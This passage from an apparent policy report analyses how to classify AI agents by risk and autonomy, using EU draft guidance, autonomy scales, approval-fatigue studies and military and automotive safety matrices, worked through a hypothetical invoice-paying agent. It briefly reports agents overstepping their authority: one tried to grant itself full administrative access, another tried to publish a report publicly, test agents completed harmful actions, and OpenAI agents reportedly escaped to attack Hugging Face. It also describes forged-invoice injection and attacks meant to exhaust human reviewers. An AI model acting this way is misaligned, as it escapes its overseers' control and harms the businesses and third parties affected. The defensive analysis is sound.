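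The provider also writes most of the evidence used to classify its system. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system's intended purpose is determined from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Including sales material is a useful safeguard because it makes it harder for a vendor to tell regulators that its product only files job applications while telling customers that it finds the best candidates. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that exempts a listed system must also record its reasons and register the system. If authorities check the classification, they can overrule it and penalize a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

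Honest providers also make mistakes when classifying their systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 practitioners at one large company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems from their own work. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, nine of them with whether other EU product law already requires an outside assessment. Participants in the observed sessions struggled even with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Because each participant classified a different system, the study could not measure how often two people would agree on the same system's class.

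The appliedAI Institute took a larger sample of 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the products' risk class, and two reviewers then checked every result. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups, often because the class depended on where a customer would use the product. For example, shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics.

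Of the other 559 start-ups, 25.4% had a high-risk product, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The real gap is probably smaller, because the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest product and ignored the exemption for minor tasks.

The models' answers matched the final class for 89.6% of these start-ups. Most of the errors were overcautious, with the models classing 49 start-ups as high-risk that the reviewers considered low-risk. But the reviewers were checking the models' answers, which may have biased them towards agreeing. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) reports a similar figure, 85% agreement between two of its authors and a language model on 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices.

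The best figures on agreement between people come from a related task, sorting the Act's requirements rather than AI systems. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of these requirements into categories. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about whether a requirement pointed to a risk specific to AI.

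None of these figures shows how often two people working separately would put the same AI system in the same class. A regulator could find out cheaply by asking 20 providers to classify the same 50 systems from written descriptions and comparing the answers. If the providers often disagreed, the regulator could rewrite the criteria before the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### Staying just below the line

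Any threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. Engineers estimate that training a language model takes roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which is over the EU's threshold. If the developer cuts the data to 16 trillion tokens, the total falls below the threshold, to 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The developer then avoids the presumption of systemic risk, though the model may be almost as capable.

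This is much less of a problem when the threshold measures the danger itself rather than a stand-in for it. If a rule put agents that can pay out more than $100,000 a day in a stricter class, the company might cut its agent's daily limit from $1 million to $99,000. It would avoid the stricter requirements, but a thief could also steal about 90% less in a day.

The company could also run eleven agents at $99,000 each, which would restore the original risk while keeping every agent in the lower class. Bank customers can try the same trick. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The Commission's draft guidelines apply a similar principle to a system's purpose, treating linked agents as one system when together they serve a high-risk use. A rule based on money would have to add up what all of a company's agents can pay out.

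## How can degrees of autonomy be defined and measured?

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's approval. Engineers first wrote scales of autonomy for undersea vehicles and cars, and researchers have since written several for AI agents. These scales describe well what a company intends its agent to do, but they describe what happens in practice less reliably, because people approve actions without reading them and agents sometimes do more than anyone allowed.

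### Undersea vehicles and cars

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its short history with the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described in 1978 for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 it decides everything, including whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 and 6 differ most when the person isn't paying attention, because a level 5 system does nothing while a level 6 system acts.

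Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale by grading different kinds of work separately. For example, a company could let software read every invoice on its own but have an employee make every payment.

The best-known scale is J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself, but the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 car also handles its own failures, and a level 5 car can do all of this anywhere. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels as depending on who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong and where the car is.

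The third factor is the "operational design domain", the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as types of road, speeds and weather. Only level 5 has no such limits. SAE ties the other levels to stated conditions because a buyer can't learn much from a level alone. A shuttle that circles a closed campus at walking pace and a robotaxi that serves a whole city can both be level 4, but only the robotaxi is suited to city traffic. Testers can also use the conditions to decide where to test a system.

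An agent's level needs stated conditions for the same reason. The invoice agent's conditions might be that invoices are in dollars, come from approved suppliers, and are for goods the company ordered. The idea is harder to apply to agents because a forged invoice, unlike snow, is deliberately made to look ordinary, so the agent may not notice that it has left its operating conditions.

### The user's role

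*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It names its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans the work | Starting or approving each action |
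| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Giving detailed feedback |
| L4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Approving those actions, and setting when the agent must ask |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and task of reporting on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L2, the user does the data analysis and the agent does the reading. At L4, the agent does both but asks the user for a password when a database requires one. At L5, it delivers the finished report. The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can lower an agent's level without using a weaker model.

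The scale's "user" can be another AI agent, so an L1 agent that takes its orders from a second agent could run for days without any person involved. A legislator who used the scale in a security standard would have to specify that the operator or approver is a human.

### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose that developers prove an agent's level to outsiders with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The developer sends the case and a working copy of the agent to a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company. The third party runs its own private tests and, if the agent passes, issues a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate.

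It is difficult to prove that an agent operates "no higher" than its level. Suppose the third party runs 300 tests and the agent never oversteps. A common statistical rule, three divided by the number of tests, then gives 95% confidence that the agent oversteps in fewer than 1% of cases, provided the tests resemble its real work. An agent that makes 200 payments a day could still overstep almost twice a day. Tests alone would therefore make a weak autonomy case. Evidence that other software blocks the agent from acting above its level would make a much stronger one.

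### Profiles and permissions

A single autonomy level leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (their effect on their surroundings), the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. They profile the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaGo and a Waymo car both choose their own actions, but only the car's mistakes can injure people.

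A profile gives a regulator more information than a single level, but it is harder to turn into rules. Five grades on each of four dimensions would produce 625 possible profiles, and someone would have to decide which duties each one carries.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales. They work for ExxonMobil, where the scales are meant to fit into the company's existing reviews of AI projects. One scale, from C1 to C5, grades what an agent can do. The other, from A1 to A5, grades what the company allows it to do:

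- At A1 the agent performs single tasks when a person calls on it.
- At A2 it gives advice, and people carry it out.
- At A3 it acts, but a person approves its actions, or the company can reverse them or limit the damage.
- At A4 people set goals and limits in advance and don't supervise the steps, even if some are irreversible.
- At A5 people set only policies.

An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can be given, so a C3 agent can be allowed A3 at most. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, reviewers lower the level until it is acceptable. One ExxonMobil agent, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems. Another helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but only gives advice, because a wrong decision about equipment down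 a well is hard to undo.

The ceiling and the questions about reversibility make this the most practical of the scales for a company deciding how to deploy an agent. But the company grades itself, and Zheng and colleagues leave for future work the question of how consistently reviewers assign levels.

Other scales use the same numbers for different things. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky that runs from L0 to L5. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes levels L0 to L4 for coding agents. An agent must earn each level with evidence of checked work and loses it automatically if its results get worse.

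| Scale | What level 3 means |
|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | The car drives itself, and the driver takes over when it asks |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent does most of the work and consults the user |
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent acts, with approval, reversal or damage control |
| Mirsky, in *Agents of Chaos* | The agent recognises when a task is beyond it and hands over to a person |
| Khan and K S | The agent runs other agents, and a person checks samples |

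Even the word "agent" has no standard definition (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026), so a law that refers to an agent's level has to define both "agent" and "level".

*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects levels of autonomy as a "fallacy", arguing that autonomy is a difference in how engineers build a system, not a matter of degree. The objection has some force, because an agent that gives bad advice causes different kinds of problems from one that acts on it. But a scale can mark that difference, as ExxonMobil's does between A2 and A3, and regulators would still need to distinguish among agents that act.

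### Four facts behind one number

A security standard needs to account for four properties of an agent that a single autonomy level may not show: whether a person approves its actions, how much authority it has, how long it runs unattended and how capable it is. Each can change while the other three stay the same.

| | The invoice agent now | A change to this fact alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | None needed up to $5,000 | An employee approves every payment |
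| Authority | Can pay out $1 million a day | The limit per invoice rises to $50,000 |
| Time unattended | Up to five working days, until somebody checks the bank statement | Somebody checks the statement every evening |
| Capability | That of the rented model | The vendor switches to a stronger model |

Only requiring approval for every payment clearly lowers the agent's level on Feng's scale. Raising the payment limit would not change the level, and neither would checking the statement daily, even though the daily check would cut the maximum loss by 80%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades research systems from 0 to 5, likewise says that developers must report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk.

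Data on real agents also show that more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score 998,481 actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks of whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. Fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

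### Reading the code

An examiner can learn a lot about an agent's autonomy without running it. In the study by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software kit for making agents. They scored five features as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions the agent can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and whether people can see what it is doing. Some of this information is easy to find. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input that can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

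Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters. They agreed fairly well on how often the agent consults a person (0.65) but poorly on what actions it can take (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools. The poor agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since the available actions make up most of an agent's authority.

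Code also doesn't show what an agent's credentials allow it to do, so an inspector has to check those as well. Two companies could run identical copies of the invoice agent, one with bank credentials that allow payments of up to $5,000 and the other with credentials that allow up to $500,000.

Feng and colleagues add that little can be learned from code about how an agent and its user work together. They suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first let the agent work alone and then add more human help in each round until it reaches a set success rate. The amount of help determines its level. The method suits agents that stop and wait for approval, but it could underrate the autonomy of an agent that makes frequent mistakes. An agent that never consults anyone and often gets the answer wrong would fail the first round and succeed only with help, so testers might grade it L3 even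 though it would act alone in use.

### Observing real use

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's instruction and its next stop. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The growth stayed steady when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design contributed to it as well as the model's capability.

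New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible for software, where a user can test the result and undo it. It would be a poor way to supervise payments, because interrupting the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

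In the wider sample of customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Both figures are also less certain because Anthropic couldn't tell real work from tests or link separate actions into one session. A company that runs its own agent doesn't have these problems. It can use its payment records to count exactly how many payments an employee approved, and an auditor can repeat the count.

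### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon, often quoted as a measure of autonomy, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview and warns that METR's current tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably.

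METR's time horizon measures a model's capability. It doesn't show how long the model runs, and METR's tests involve neither a user nor real consequences, so nobody can determine an agent's level of autonomy from the time horizon alone. A 50% success rate would also be too low for work such as paying invoices. Regulators can still treat the time horizon as a warning that companies will soon be able to leave agents alone with longer jobs.

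### Approval by habit

Many safeguards for agents depend on a person approving risky actions, but people often approve them out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users approve out of habit.

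In a more direct test described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

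Anthropic was promoting auto mode as a replacement for approval, so it had an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in the experiment, and a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

People were more careful in a separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one still approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task (40.3%). Each of them saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one, and people may look harder when bad requests are common. In the first 94 participants analysed, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step review (95% confidence interval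 10 to 40 points).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. These reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works, but they do show that some requests give a careful user too little information to make a decision.

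The invoice agent could make up to 200 requests a day if a clerk had to approve every payment. If clerks behaved like Anthropic's testers, which nobody has shown, they would give the last 150 almost no scrutiny. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people often judged an agent's work by whether it visibly functioned, and they checked carefully again after visible failures. Fraud would give the clerk few such reminders, because a payment to a thief's account looks like any other payment until the real supplier complains.

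An attacker could exploit this by sending dozens of small, genuine-looking invoices before the forged one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire out human reviewers.

Approval requests seem to work better when they are less frequent and cover more important decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval but only 3% of its individual requests, although plans also give users more to disagree with. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether an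 action can be undone. The invoice agent might ask an employee to approve only payments to new bank accounts, perhaps a handful a day.

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this slows work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the evidence mostly supports it on this point. If a standard required only "human approval", a company could pass by having an employee click "approve" 200 times a day. A better standard would require companies to plant bad payments among the requests and measure what share the employee catches.

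### Agents that exceed their level

An agent may also do more than its assigned level permits. At L4, an agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved difficulty.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where one fact made the requested action harmful. A DeepSeek model always received the page with that fact before it had to decide, yet it went ahead in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an extra email that the task didn't require, agents in the main comparison opened that email in at most 6% of runs and nearly always completed the harmful action. A DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on opened the email in 48% of runs. It completed the harmful action in 14% of those runs, compared with 88% of the runs where it didn't open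 the email. The invoice agent could therefore easily miss a warning about a supplier's changed bank details if the warning was in an email it had no reason to open.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

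Agents also try to exceed the authority they were given. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public website. Auto mode blocked both attempts. No similar barrier stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

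An assigned autonomy level reliably limits an agent only if something other than the model enforces it. For example, a hidden command in an invoice might override a $5,000 payment limit that is written only in the agent's instructions. If the company's payment software blocks any payment above $5,000 that lacks an employee's signature, the agent can't pay $6,000 on its own, whatever its model outputs.

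Enforcement can't guarantee that an agent does its permitted work properly, so its autonomy level should also depend on its results. Khan and K S studied 45 sessions of coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent changed code ended with no check after the last change. The sessions came from a single developer, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. They propose demoting an agent automatically when its record worsens, which is still sensible because a company can measure that record from its own logs.

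### The invoice agent's level

On Feng's scale, the invoice agent is at L4, assuming it sends invoices above $5,000 to an employee for approval. If the agent could not ask for approval and the employee could only switch it off, it would be at L5. L4 slightly understates the agent's autonomy, because the employee is only an observer for the payments it makes alone.

It operates at A4 on ExxonMobil's scale because nobody approves the smaller payments and a payment to a fraudster is often impossible to recover. The company could argue for A3 on the grounds that its payment limits reduce the damage, but they still allow a loss of $1 million a day.

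The agent's capability is probably C3, because it follows a fixed procedure and doesn't plan open-ended work, even if the model inside it could. The framework limits C3 agents to A3 at most, so on a strict reading the company is giving the agent too much freedom. The company could bring the agent down to A3 by holding each payment for a day so that an employee could cancel it, but this would help only if someone reviewed the pending payments.

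Raising the payment limit to $50,000 would leave the agent at L4 and A4, because both levels describe what the employee does, not how much money is at stake. Under ExxonMobil's method, the company would at least have to reconsider whether it accepts the risk.

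## How do risk class and autonomy level together decide what is required?

A standard can combine risk class and autonomy level in a table, with how much harm a system could do on one axis and how much control people keep over it on the other. Each cell sets how much analysis and testing the system needs. The US military grades software this way, and carmakers use a related method for functions such as steering. None of the main AI laws does this for agents, though there are proposals to do so.

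### Severity and control in military software

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of an accident combined with its probability. For a metal part, they can estimate the probability from how often similar parts have broken. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, rejects this method for software because past data can't show how likely a new program is to fail. It replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the equipment. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), makes only light changes, and the details below come from the 2012 text.

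The standard has five control categories:

1. **Autonomous:** the software acts, and nobody can detect and stop a mistake in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another system must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. **Influential:** the software only informs decisions, and the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
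5. **No safety impact:** the software controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety information.

It also has four grades of severity. For example, an accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, and marginal if the worst injury would make someone miss a day or more of work. Each grade has an equivalent in money. The table gives an index for each combination, with 1 the strictest.

| Control category | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to under $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to under $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
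|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. Software that flies an unmanned aircraft with no way for anyone to intervene could kill people, so it gets index 1. Software that only suggests a route to a pilot might get index 3, even though a crash would be just as deadly.

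The index sets the minimum work needed to find out how much the software adds to the risk; it does not measure the risk itself. If a project skips the work for index 1, it must record the risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. That choice is defensible in the military, where a representative of the people exposed must agree before anyone accepts a high risk, but it would work badly in a civilian mandate. If OpenAI had formally accepted the risk that its test agents might escape, it would also have accepted that risk on behalf of Hugging Face, which had no say.

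### A driver's ability to recover

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers the safety of electronics in cars. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a car steering out of its lane, and rate three things:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are life-threatening or fatal.
- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
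- **Controllability** runs from C1 to C3. At C1 almost any driver could avoid the harm, and at C3 many could not.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D (the strictest). The standard uses a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough. A fault that could suddenly steer a car into oncoming traffic on any ordinary drive might get S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10 and level D. If tests showed that most drivers could correct the steering in time, controllability would improve to C2 and the level would fall to C. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives steering as an example of level D and the radio or video player as an example of level A.

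The degree of automation affects controllability, one of the three ratings, but is not itself rated. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, applied ISO 26262 to systems that keep a car centred in its lane, at all five SAE levels of automation. A driver who is watching the road at level 2 may catch a steering fault that a driver at level 3 misses, so an engineer has good reason to rate the fault as harder to control at level 3.

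Controllability is useful for agents because it depends on whether someone could prevent the harm, whatever the agent's official autonomy level. It is hard to estimate for a car because engineers need the rating early in the design, before they can test how drivers react to the finished warnings. A company with a payment agent can estimate it more easily, because it can test its staff with planted invoices.

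Exposure is less useful for security. Nobody chooses how often roads are icy, but an attacker can choose to send a forged invoice when the accounts team is short-staffed. A cautious assessor would therefore give the highest exposure rating to any agent that strangers can email.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so NHTSA's lane-centring study left out cases in which working sensors misread the road. An agent that accepts a forged invoice as real is more like a working camera that misreads the road than a broken camera, so a standard for agents would also have to cover errors made by working systems.

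The car standard, ISO 26262, and the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, each cover something the other does not. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in military projects because the military standard gives little detail on which safeguards suit each level of risk.

### Proposals for AI agents

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis proposes the closest thing to a matrix for agents. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group that publishes security guidance. He argues that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and that companies should choose controls based on both an agent's autonomy and the kind of action it can take. He works through one example, payments, for three of his six autonomy levels.

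| Level | What people do | Suggested control on payments | Who authorises the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carry out every action | None given | Not stated |
| 1 | Approve each action | Approval of each transaction | Business owner |
| 2 | Approve a plan or batch | Limits on each batch | Manager and security team |
| 3 | Set limits and handle exceptions | Limits on amounts and vendors | Formal review board |
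| 4 | Watch for anomalies | None given; he asks whether any AI should have this freedom | Senior executives |
| 5 | Provide only strategic oversight | None given; he considers it unsuitable for companies today | Nobody |

The invoice agent is at level 3. Reavis's example of this level is an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000 and refers larger ones to a person. The company would need a review board's permission and a list of vendors the agent may pay, in addition to the existing $5,000 limit.

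Reavis proposes these levels for discussion, not as a CSA standard, and he is unsure whether they are worth developing. He also leaves open how an auditor could verify that an agent operates at its claimed level, so a regulator could not adopt the scheme as it stands.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes stricter testing as autonomy increases across four levels. An L0 agent suggests actions, an L1 agent proposes plans for approval, an L2 agent acts within limits and asks when it is unsure, and an L3 agent acts alone and reports afterwards. Agents at higher levels must face more test scenarios and pass a larger share of them. An agent that passes gets a certificate for the version tested.

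The rule is sensible, but Luong Tuan and Sanyal present it as an axiom and don't derive it from evidence. It also doesn't account for severity, so an L3 agent that sorts holiday photos unsupervised would face a harder test than an L2 agent that moves $1 million a day. Even a 99% pass mark would be too low for an agent that makes 200 payments a day.

Adding more scenarios helps only if they test for different dangers. Luong Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios based on a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. The first method's lead over a plainly prompted language model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the best method missed about half of the requirements, so a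 standard should specify what the scenarios must cover as well as how many are needed.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal modelled their levels on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which they describe as making oversight proportionate to risk. The military and car standards follow the same principle, but an auditor also needs to know how much oversight a particular risk requires.

### The invoice agent in the military matrix

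Read literally, MIL-STD-882E doesn't cover the invoice agent, because it deals with unintentional accidents and a thief diverts payments on purpose. The standard counts financial losses such as repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines, so a regulator that borrowed the matrix would have to add stolen money. The regulator would also have to decide how many days of losses to count, because the standard treats a series of events as one accident but doesn't say how long the series can last.

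At its present limits, the agent can lose $1 million in a day, or $5 million before the weekly check of the bank statement. Both figures are in the critical range. Nobody can stop a payment before it leaves the account, which puts the agent in control category 1. Its index is therefore 1, the strictest.

Now suppose the bank refuses to let the agent pay out more than $50,000 a day. Counted over one day, the loss is negligible and the index falls to 4. Over five working days, the agent could lose $250,000, which is marginal and gives an index of 3. The five-day count is more realistic because the company could lose that much before noticing. If somebody also checked the statement every evening, the one-day count would be right.

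Alternatively, the company could keep the original limits and have a clerk approve every payment. The company could still lose $5 million if the clerk approves everything, but the control category changes. A strict assessor would choose category 2 because a clerk working alone is only one safeguard. To reach category 3, the company would need more independent safeguards, such as software that blocks any payment to an account number that staff haven't confirmed by phone.

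| Arrangement | Possible loss before detection | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | $5 million (critical) | 1 | 1 |
| Cap of $50,000 a day | $250,000 (marginal) | 1 | 3 |
| Cap and a daily check of the statement | $50,000 (negligible) | 1 | 4 |
| Clerk approves every payment | $5 million (critical) | 2 | 2 |
| Clerk and independent safeguards | $5 million (critical) | 3 | 3 |
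| Cap and clerk | $250,000 (marginal) | 2 | 3 |

The cap reduces the required work more than the clerk does, and it costs less to run. Once the cap is in place, adding a clerk does not change the index.

Even the modest credit for the clerk may be too generous. A mandatory rule at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, sets the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1 (Department of the Air Force, 2026). The centre's engineers therefore cannot rate an accident as unlikely if a person is the main safeguard against it. In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, far above that range. A clerk who approved payments as carelessly should not lower the agent's index at all.

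The same Air Force rule requires engineers to explain any safeguard that reduces severity by more than one grade. The cap alone lowers the agent's severity by one grade, from critical to marginal. Together, the cap and the daily check lower it by two grades, so the company would have to explain the reduction. It could do so with one line of arithmetic, provided the bank enforces the cap.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a safeguard against a critical accident is itself safety-critical, so the company would have to make sure the cap works, for instance by trying to exceed it. This is much easier than analysing the agent, because a spending cap is a few lines of ordinary code, whereas nobody can read a language model's weights and predict what it will do with every invoice. The company also rents the model and doesn't have the weights. It could probably never complete the analysis that index 1 requires,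 so it would have to limit the agent or stop using it for payments. That seems reasonable for an agent that can lose $5 million in a week.

### A matrix or the stricter grade

A simpler rule would grade severity and control separately and apply the stricter grade. FIPS 200 similarly takes the highest of three impact ratings. This kind of rule is easy to audit, and a company can't use a good rating on one axis to excuse a bad one on the other.

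This simplicity has a serious drawback for agents. The invoice agent is in control category 1, so it would stay at the strictest grade even after the company cut the possible loss by 95%. An unsupervised agent that sorts holiday photos would get the same grade. Companies would have no reason to limit what their autonomous agents can do, even though such limits are often the cheapest way to make agents safer.

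A matrix lowers the requirements for systems with that kind of limit, so it is the better choice if the limits are real. The bottom row of the military matrix needs changing, though, because it requires no safety work for category 5 software, however severe an accident would be. A company could put a test agent in that category because it believes the agent is isolated from anything dangerous. That belief could be wrong, and OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents too. A standard for agents should therefore require some testing of every agent that has tools, including tests of whatever is supposed to contain it.

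### Jumps at the boundaries

If losses are counted over one day, the invoice agent is exactly on the boundary between critical and marginal severity. Lowering the company's limit from $5,000 to $4,999 would reduce the possible daily loss by only $200, to $999,800, but it would change the severity from critical to marginal and raise the index from 1 to 3. The company would then no longer have to analyze the design and the code.

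Counting five days only moves the boundary, so the same jump happens when the limit falls from $1,000 to $999. A regulator could make companies double their estimates to allow for error, but this would move the boundary again.

It would be better to let the amount of testing rise gradually while the other requirements stay in steps. Engineers can run any number of tests, but reviewing only half a program's code makes little sense. Suppose a standard required 100 test scenarios for every $100,000 an agent could lose. The invoice agent would need 250 scenarios with the cap and 5,000 without it. If it passed them all and they resembled its real work, its true failure rate would probably be below 1.2% after 250 scenarios, or below 0.06% after 5,000. The figure of 100 is invented, and someone would have to justify the real one.

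### Many agents acting together

MIL-STD-882E tells engineers to reconsider the control category of older software when they connect it to other systems. Agents need the same treatment.

A company with 20 branches might give each one its own invoice agent, capped at $50,000 a day. Assessed separately, each agent could lose $250,000 in a week and gets index 3. Together they could lose $5 million, which puts the company back at index 1. The losses are added up because 20 copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on one can use it on all of them. Adding them up might be too pessimistic for 20 clerks, who are unlikely to all fall for the same forged invoice in the same week.

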